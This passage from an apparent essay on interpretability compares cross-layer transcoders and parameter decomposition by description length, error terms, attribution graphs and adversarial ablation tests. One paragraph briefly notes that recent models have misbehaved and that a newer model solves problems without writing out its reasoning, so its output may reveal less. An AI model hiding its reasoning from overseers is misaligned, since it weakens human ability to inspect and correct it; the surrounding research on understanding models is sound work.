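L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token in each layer, and e is the number of features per layer divided by d. The first term in the brackets counts the decoders from each layer to the later ones, and the second counts the encoders. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with 16 layers and d = 2,048, they take e = 48:

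(120 + 16) × 48 × 2,048² ≈ 27.4 billion

The MLP blocks that this transcoder replaces have 0.8 billion weights, so the replacement is 34 times as large. The formula leaves out the decoders from each layer to itself, which Ameisen and colleagues include. Adding those 16 matrices gives 30.6 billion parameters. Draye and colleagues trained a smaller transcoder, with e = 32, which has 18.3 billion parameters by the original formula.

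Much of this size comes from writing across layers, because the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. But separate transcoders for each layer, with the same number of features, would still have 6.4 billion parameters in total, eight times as many as the MLP blocks. Each transcoder would have 98,304 features, while each MLP block has 8,192 neurons.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers. The transcoder has only 32,768 features per layer, but its decoders alone contain 666 matrices of 134 million numbers each.

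| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the whole model | 1.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Weights in its MLP blocks | 0.8 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Parameters in the transcoder | 27.4 billion | 94.2 billion |

These counts are upper bounds on description length, because a receiver who has the original model, the training text and the training program can rebuild the transcoder by repeating its training. Draye and colleagues trained on 307 million tokens, which take about 650 megabytes at 17 bits per token. The original model takes 2.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Together they take about 3.1 gigabytes, compared with 37 gigabytes for the transcoder's parameters, so most of those parameters hold no new information. But this description contains the original model, so it can't show that the replacement is shorter. Because the transcoder discards part of what the MLP blocks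 compute, a shorter description might exist, but nobody has found one.

### The dictionary and the list

Transcoders do make one thing much shorter, which is the account of what is active on a particular token. The total length of such an account has two parts:

total = length(dictionary) + Σ length(list for token t)

The dictionary holds the decoder vectors, and the sender transmits it once. The list gives the active features and their strengths, and the sender transmits a new one for every token. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use this division to score sparse autoencoders. For a dictionary of D features with L₀ of them active, they give an upper bound on the length of the list:

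L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

A token's activations can be described by listing its active features, using B bits for each feature's strength and log₂ D bits to identify it among D features. For a GPT-2 small autoencoder with 25,000 features, about 65 active per token, and 7 bits for each strength, the list takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations.

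Those 1,405 bits don't include the dictionary, whose 19.2 million numbers take 307 million bits at 16 bits each. The list saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the activations, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 77,000 tokens. But a receiver who has the network and the text can compute every activation exactly and doesn't need the list.

For the 30-million-feature transcoder, listing a hundred features for a single token, with 7 bits for the strength of each, would take about 3,200 bits, the same as 400 characters of plain text. A person reading that list would still have to look up what each feature means. If every feature had a ten-word label, the labels would fill about 3,000 books of 100,000 words. That is far too much to learn, but people could look up just the hundred labels they need for each token, provided the labels are accurate.

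### Sparser is not always shorter

Researchers usually train these dictionaries to keep the number of active features low, which can make the dictionary longer without making the lists shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts, A and B, that sometimes occur together. One dictionary could have a feature for each concept. Another could have three features, one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both together. The second dictionary always has fewer active features on average, because it uses one feature when A and B occur together and the first uses two.

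Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. Adding a third feature for tokens where both occur lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, but raises the number of bits needed to specify which features are active from 0.938 to 0.954 per token. If the concepts nearly always occur together, the three-feature dictionary needs fewer bits. Minimising description length therefore favours adding the combined feature only when the concepts occur together often enough, while minimising the number of active features always favours adding it.

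Ayonrinde and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions are easy to interpret. They trained autoencoders of different widths on handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The widest learned whole digits, much like storing a copy of the data, and the narrowest learned small spots. The autoencoder with the shortest description had a width in between and learned features that look like pen strokes. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye, and digits break down into strokes in an obvious way. A language model's activations may not break down as obviously.

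They also require that a person be able to understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations. They call this independent additivity, and description length doesn't capture it. A dictionary of D features has about D²/2 pairs, so if its features only made sense in combination, it would be unreadable however few bits it took.

### An exact match on one prompt

The full replacement model is a poor copy of the original, so Ameisen and colleagues explain individual outputs with a second version, the local replacement model. They run the original on one prompt and record the difference between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's estimate. They then add these differences back as error terms and freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The local model's outputs then match the original's exactly.

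That match doesn't measure the quality of the features. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error terms would contain the MLP blocks' entire output. The local model also depends on the original, which has to run first to supply the error terms.

Error terms take many bits to describe, too. For Qwen3-8B-Base, each token needs 36 × 4,096, or about 147,000, error values. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, so an ideal code needs about ½·log₂(1/0.27) = 0.94 fewer bits for each error value than for each original output. If the original outputs took 7 bits each, the errors would take about 6 bits each, or 890,000 bits per token. The list of 360 active features takes 9,800 bits. An exact description of one token's MLP outputs would be about 1% features and 99% corrections, not counting the dictionary. A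 lossless description has to include all these corrections, though most may not matter for the model's output.

From the local model, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is how active s is and w_(s→t) is the weight of the connection between them on this prompt. Freezing the attention patterns makes these effects add up, so the edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold.

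In one of their examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention. The graph can't show this because attribution graphs trace the information that attention moves between tokens, but not why attention moves it.

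Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people group similar features by hand to get a diagram they can follow, and that diagram covers only one prompt. The transcoder's weights describe connections that hold across prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found them harder to interpret because the weights also connect many features that rarely occur together.

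### How much still runs through the errors?

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error terms, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error terms.

Zhuo and colleagues report both for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts that the model completed correctly and that were not trivial:

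| Transcoder | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Equal number of features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK, their own method, activates the 360 strongest features on each token, wherever they are in the network. A completeness score of 0.902 still leaves much of the influence on the output unexplained, because losses accumulate along a path. If each step keeps 90% of the influence, about five steps reduce it to 0.617. So 38% of the influence on the output comes from numbers that nobody has interpreted, even with the attention patterns taken as given.

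The JumpReLU transcoder has the second-best replacement score even though it reconstructs the MLP outputs least accurately. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes. A higher score can therefore come with a longer list of active features. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but the models and test conditions differ between the two studies.

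Unexplained variance falls slowly as dictionaries grow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduces it by about 11%, and doubling the number active at once reduces it by about 9%. If the first trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, or a transcoder with 7 trillion parameters for a model with 8 billion. If the two trends combine, increasing both numbers about 11 times would achieve the same reduction, but that would still take a trillion parameters and nearly 4,000 active features per token. One would expect such a slow decline if the MLP blocks handle a long tail of rare cases, but a poor training method could also produce it.

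### When two steps become one

A transcoder could reproduce every output and still give the wrong account of the steps. In 2026, researchers tested this on a tiny network whose steps they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

In the first layer, four neurons detect the ways a can differ from b and the ways c can differ from d. A single neuron in the second layer checks whether both pairs differ. Removing that neuron makes the network fail.

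A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is "true". Anyone reading the features would conclude that the network works in one step. Separate transcoders for each layer, which can't write to a later layer's output, recovered the second step. The cross-layer transcoder used eight features to replace five neurons, so it wasn't shorter than the layers it replaced.

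The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, and by Pythagoras' theorem, the combined length of nine equally long vectors at right angles is only three times the length of one. One feature that writes to nine layers therefore adds about three units to the penalty, while nine separate features would add nine.

A transcoder is supposed to show how the network reached its answer, and here it didn't, but there are good reasons not to conclude much from this example. A network with 16 inputs is the easiest case for a lookup table, and in a large model the table might need far too many features to be worth learning. The function can also be computed in one layer, so a reader who only wants to predict the network's answers loses nothing on those 16 inputs. A stronger demonstration would use inputs other than +1 and −1 to show that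 the two versions disagree.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders spread them evenly. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers. But in Zhuo and colleagues' transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, the sixteenth of 36 layers had the most active features, with both JumpReLU and Cross-Layer TopK. The early layers still received more features than their difficulty would suggest, so a bias toward them may be real but not dominant. In one trial on Qwen 3 models, penalizing each layer's decoder vectors separately made little difference to how features were spread across layers, which casts some doubt on the idea that the penalty causes the bias.

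The choice of transcoder can change a researcher's explanation of how a model makes a prediction. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Separate transcoders for each layer revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". The same intervention worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its graph appeared to show only memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true steps, so either explanation could be wrong, but the experiment on the invented licence favours the one from the per-layer transcoders.

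Ameisen and colleagues knew that a replacement model might use different mechanisms from the original. To check their graphs, they changed a feature's activity in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The results generally agreed, with some deviations. Such checks would reveal a shortcut only if they disturbed the step that the transcoder had skipped.

### Is a second network necessary?

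Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the premise behind learning a dictionary, that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of the neuron responses examined have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found at most 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

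If Cammarata is right, researchers could use the original neurons as the dictionary, with no extra parameters and no error terms. This would fit Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons work as well as autoencoder features for building small circuits. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response has to be before one ignores it, as the essay acknowledges. They also measure whether people can label neurons, and labels alone don't explain how millions of connections combine them. (Parameter decomposition takes a different route and divides up the original weights themselves.)

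Anthropic's team has moved away from the project that led to its transcoders. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

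The shift is weaker evidence for the incompressibility argument than it might seem, because Lindsey's reasons for it would apply even if a complete account were within reach. Recent models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written output may reveal less. The difficulty of giving a complete account is stronger evidence, because this team had trained a dictionary of 30 million features and still needed error terms to explain a single prompt.

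## Can the parameters be explained piece by piece?

Transcoders swap some of a network's weights for new ones. Parameter decomposition keeps the original weights and rewrites them as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that any one input needs only a few. For the doubling network with w3 = 5, a natural split is

(1.7318, 0.2682, 5) = (1.7318, 0.2682, 0) + (0, 0, 5)

Inputs from 0 to 9 need only the first part, and inputs above 10 need both. The two parts add up exactly to the weights. Researchers hope that a language model's weights divide in a similar way, with perhaps one part for closing brackets and another for a fact about golf.

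### From whole-network parts to rank-one parts

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) aimed to minimize the description length of the parts a network uses on each input. The parts should add up to the network's weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. Their method used gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, to estimate each part's influence on the output. It then kept the most influential parts and trained them to reproduce the output without the others.

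This method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but each part contained as many numbers as the whole network. Splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 such parts would take 280 billion numbers. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many parts an input needs, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a part completely.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row:

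[2 4; 4 8] = [1; 2] · [2 4]

The row of a rank-one part determines which pattern in the incoming activations the part responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the output. In a 768 × 768 weight matrix, a rank-one part takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. The new method also replaced gradients with small trained networks that predict how necessary each part is on each input. These predictions were tested by weakening the supposedly unnecessary parts at random.

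In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied this method to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing one part for "Kobe" and one for "Bryant" made the model much less likely to answer "basketball", with little effect on the golf sentence. They warn that a decomposition covering so little of a network can add new computations to the parts it isn't using.

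*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reported the first decomposition of a complete language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), replaces purely random weakening with a test that also searches for the most damaging combination.

### What the parts have to satisfy

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ U_c · V_cᵀ + Δ

where U_c is the column and V_cᵀ the row of part c, and Δ is a remainder containing whatever the parts fail to reproduce. With Δ included, the sum is exact by definition. That would be an empty achievement if Δ did any of the work, so training penalises its size and always treats it as unnecessary. The network has to keep working when Δ is weak or absent.

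VPD trains a separate network to determine which parts are needed for an input. For each token, this network gives every part a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training pushes these values down so that as few parts as possible count as necessary.

The most demanding requirement is that the output must stay the same whichever unnecessary parts one removes, wholly or partly, and in any combination. The test multiplies each part by

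m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while a part with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. Removing all the unnecessary parts together would be a much weaker test. Suppose one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one shifts the score by 3, so VPD should treat both as necessary.

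It is impossible to try every combination, so VPD draws some values of r at random and leaves others to an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts them step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. In both cases, VPD measures the damage as the KL divergence from the original output.

Rank-one parts are already fairly simple, but one part can still do two unrelated things, such as one when the incoming pattern is positive and another when it is negative. VPD discourages this with a penalty that rises slightly faster than a part's frequency of use. The penalty is therefore larger for one part that matters on half of all tokens than for two parts that each matter on a quarter. Bushnaq and colleagues partly justify the penalty by description length, since the receiver needs a more precise copy of a part that affects more tokens. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error,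 each doubling in frequency requires about half a bit more per number.

### A lookup table that adds up to the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to defend the demand that the network survive every combination of ablations. In it, every training input x has its own part θ_x, which alone produces the network's exact output for x. One final part makes the total equal the network's weights and is called unnecessary on every input.

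The parts of this decomposition sum exactly to the network's parameters, and each input needs only one part. But the decomposition is a lookup table of the training data. Someone could build it without examining how the network works, and it would be useless on new inputs.

For the doubling network with the whole-number inputs 1 to 9, the table could consist of nine copies of (2, 0, 0), one for each input, and a final part of (−16.2682, 0.2682, 5). Each copy alone doubles its own input. If a second copy is also on, the network multiplies by 4, so even a weak adversary would expose the trick.

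Explanations that survive these ablations can also be combined. If one set of parts explains one input and another set explains a second, a network containing both sets should still answer both correctly. Researchers could then merge explanations of single inputs into an account of how the network closes brackets, and eventually of the whole network. Circuits found separately for each task may not combine this way.

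### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million weights, but not the embeddings. Of the 38,912 rank-one parts they started with, 9,972 stayed in use. The model needs an average of 205 of these parts per token.

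The number of parts in use seems to depend on the network rather than on how many parts are available. Between 6,500 and 7,000 parts stayed in use, by a slightly different definition of "in use", when the number available varied from half to four times the original figure. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their features, however many they had.

The parts themselves are less stable between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each part's column to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48, where 1 means the same direction and untrained parts score 0.13. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a list of parts is only one of several valid descriptions, and treating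 each part as a natural unit of the network would be a mistake.

Many parts can still be interpreted. In the second layer's attention, one part responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to the word "it". Together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair is active on nearly every token and directs attention to the previous token. This pair's weights are spread over several attention heads, so analyzing one head at a time would have split up the mechanism.

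Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing one part's column so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and they had picked a task that suited their method. Still, the edit shows that they had understood something about that part correctly.

### How much of the model do the parts recover?

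With every part on and Δ left out, the network's loss is almost the same as the original's. It rises when the unnecessary parts are weakened or removed:

| Which parts are on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All 38,912 parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary parts, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
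| Every part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of its training compute that the original network had used when it reached the same loss as the model being evaluated. A model made of only the roughly 205 necessary parts per token predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 of its 100,000 training steps.

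This measure makes small differences look large, because the last stages of training improve the loss very slowly. A rise of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing nearly a fifth of the training computation. Still, a model that has lost 88% of its training by this measure is missing a good deal, probably including a disproportionate share of rare knowledge. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. This comparison is rough, because the two models may have used their training computation with different efficiency.

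The adversary does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report that removing all the weight matrices gives about 67. A model that gave each of the 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the network is much worse than uniform guessing. The adversary can do this without changing any part that has an importance of 1.

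Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to removing inactive parts would be too strict a requirement. Inactive parts add a little random noise, which normally almost cancels out, like the small errors in the networks Gross and colleagues studied. But an adversary can choose to remove just the parts whose noise lowers a score, which changes the output even though none of those parts was doing anything useful.

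The adversary has to use the same values of r for all 128 sequences in a batch, which limits this by making it harder to exploit the noise in any single sequence. Since the collapse happens anyway, noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like. They also don't know how robust it must be for explanations of single inputs to be safely combined.

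The adversary also affects how large a circuit looks. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. A circuit of 14 parts makes the same prediction when every other part is off, but it fails completely against an adversary. For the weaker prediction of ">" straight after "u", a circuit selected to withstand the adversary had 162 parts. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say that this casts some doubt on circuits found by most other methods, which have no adversary. Some published circuits may be small because the tests were easy to pass.

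### A saving per token, but not in total

The counts below show how much shorter this description is than the weights. They are calculated from the published matrix sizes and are not results from the paper.

A rank-one part holds 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix (768 × 768) and 3,840 in an MLP matrix (768 × 3,072). The 9,972 parts in use therefore hold between 15 million numbers (if all are in attention matrices) and 38 million (if all are in MLP matrices), compared with 28.3 million in the original matrices. The 205 parts needed to process a token hold between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, or 1.1% to 2.8% of the original.

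For the second of the four layers, the published figures allow an exact count:

| Matrices in the second layer | Parts in use | Numbers in those parts | Original weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 15 | 23,040 | 589,824 | 4% |
| Key | 48 | 73,728 | 589,824 | 13% |
| Value | 226 | 347,136 | 589,824 | 59% |
| Output | 97 | 148,992 | 589,824 | 25% |
| Both MLP matrices | 462 | 1,774,080 | 4,718,592 | 38% |
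| Whole layer | 848 | 2,366,976 | 7,077,888 | 33% |

This layer gets shorter, but it has by far the fewest parts in use. The first layer has 3,709 parts in use, and at most 3,072 of them can belong to attention, because its attention matrices started with that many. The layer's parts must therefore hold at least 7.16 million numbers, slightly more than its 7.08 million weights. Similar limits for the other layers put the total for the network between 18.8 and 37.4 million. If every layer had the same mix of attention and MLP parts as the second, the total would be 27.8 million, about the size of the original network.

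Even those numbers would not restore the weights exactly without Δ, which has as many entries as the original matrices. The loss of 2.72 also comes from a network with all 38,912 parts on, which together contain 121 million numbers.

So the decomposition saves about 98% on each token and perhaps nothing on the network as a whole. We would expect this if a network stores many separate things and uses few of them at a time, as Lillicrap and Kording's argument suggests. But it doesn't prove that the total has to be long, because VPD minimises the number of parts each token needs rather than the total, and its penalty on frequent parts favours splitting them into more parts.

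The description length for a single token also depends on what the receiver already has. If the receiver has the full catalogue of parts, the sender can name 205 of them in about 2,700 bits. Otherwise the sender has to transmit the parts themselves. Assuming the same mix of parts as in the second layer, that is roughly 570,000 numbers, or 9 million bits at 16 bits each. To work out which parts a new text needs, the receiver would also have to run the network that predicts importance. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, 19 times the number of weights it helps to explain.

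Bushnaq and colleagues take both kinds of receiver into account when they group parts that tend to be necessary together. Their grouping minimises

Σ s_i · (log₂ k + α · r_i)

where s_i is how often group i is necessary, k is the number of groups, and r_i is the number of rank-one parts in the group. The first term in the brackets is the cost of naming a group to a receiver with the catalogue, and the second reflects the cost of sending its contents to one without it. The constant α sets the balance between them. There is no single correct grouping, since the best one depends on whether the reader wants to understand one output or the entire network.

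### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which a VPD part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The language model's choice was correct 37% of the time for parts from GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3-8B.

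They attribute this to VPD basing most of its training on the model's final output, which is far from the matrix. Their own method trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, and links each part to a feature of the model's activations. This method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. VPD takes a lot of tuning, and a rival team may not have found its best settings. But the result is still evidence against assuming that VPD will work on large models as it did on a small one.

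The new method produces more readable parts because it places fewer requirements on them. Training makes the parts reproduce what a matrix does to real activations, but doesn't require them to add up to the original weights or to keep working under arbitrary ablation. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's additional requirements and left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful. Without them, it is harder to rule out something like the lookup table. The parts are also not compact in total. For GPT-2 small, the 442,368 parts hold about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the matrices they decompose.

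In that model's circuit for completing sentences with the right name, Cao and colleagues found individual parts responsible for several of the known steps. Removing one pair of parts from an S-inhibition head suppressed much of its attention to the repeated name. Another head had a part for "token following a name", but the known mechanism needs "token following John", so the parts were not always specific enough to explain a step.

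### Parts used and computation performed

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a short list of the parameters that an input uses from a short description of what the network does with them. They want to describe the computation, and they treat the parameters used as a measurable stand-in for it.

The computation can take much longer to describe, because parts interact. Suppose one part sends 3 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −2. The neuron outputs 1, but the parts would produce 3 and 0 separately, so knowing what each part does alone is not enough. With 205 parts there are about 20,900 pairs, although only parts that feed the same neurons can interact this way. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the interactions are simpler than the worst case. So far they have graphed how strongly parts influence one another, but nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph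 alone.

A description of the computation can also be much shorter than the parts. In the version of the doubling network whose weights have a million random digits, any set of parts that adds up to the weights must contain all those digits, even though the network only multiplies its input by 2. Parameter decomposition can separate w3 from the rest, but it can't merge 1.7318 and 0.2682 into 2, because then the parts would no longer add up to the weights.

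Gauderis and colleagues propose a framework with more freedom, which they call compositional interpretability. It lets one reorganise a network into simpler parts as long as the network still computes the same function, a step they call compressive refinement. For example, one could merge the two paths into one multiplication by 2. Among explanations that meet a chosen standard of faithfulness, the best is the one with the shortest description.

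Their standard requires that a reader be able to reconstruct what each part does, to within a stated error, from the explanation of that part. This rules out empty explanations such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every part. If every explanation meets this standard with zero error, the reader can combine them to recover the behaviour of the whole network. With larger errors this isn't guaranteed, because even small errors in many parts can build up from layer to layer.

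VPD's current explanations fall well short of this standard. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label each of the 10,000 most frequently active parts in about eight words. The labels total about 80,000 words, the length of a book that a person could read in a few days. But nobody could reconstruct a part's 1,536 numbers, or its effect on attention, from a label such as "forms of the verb to be".
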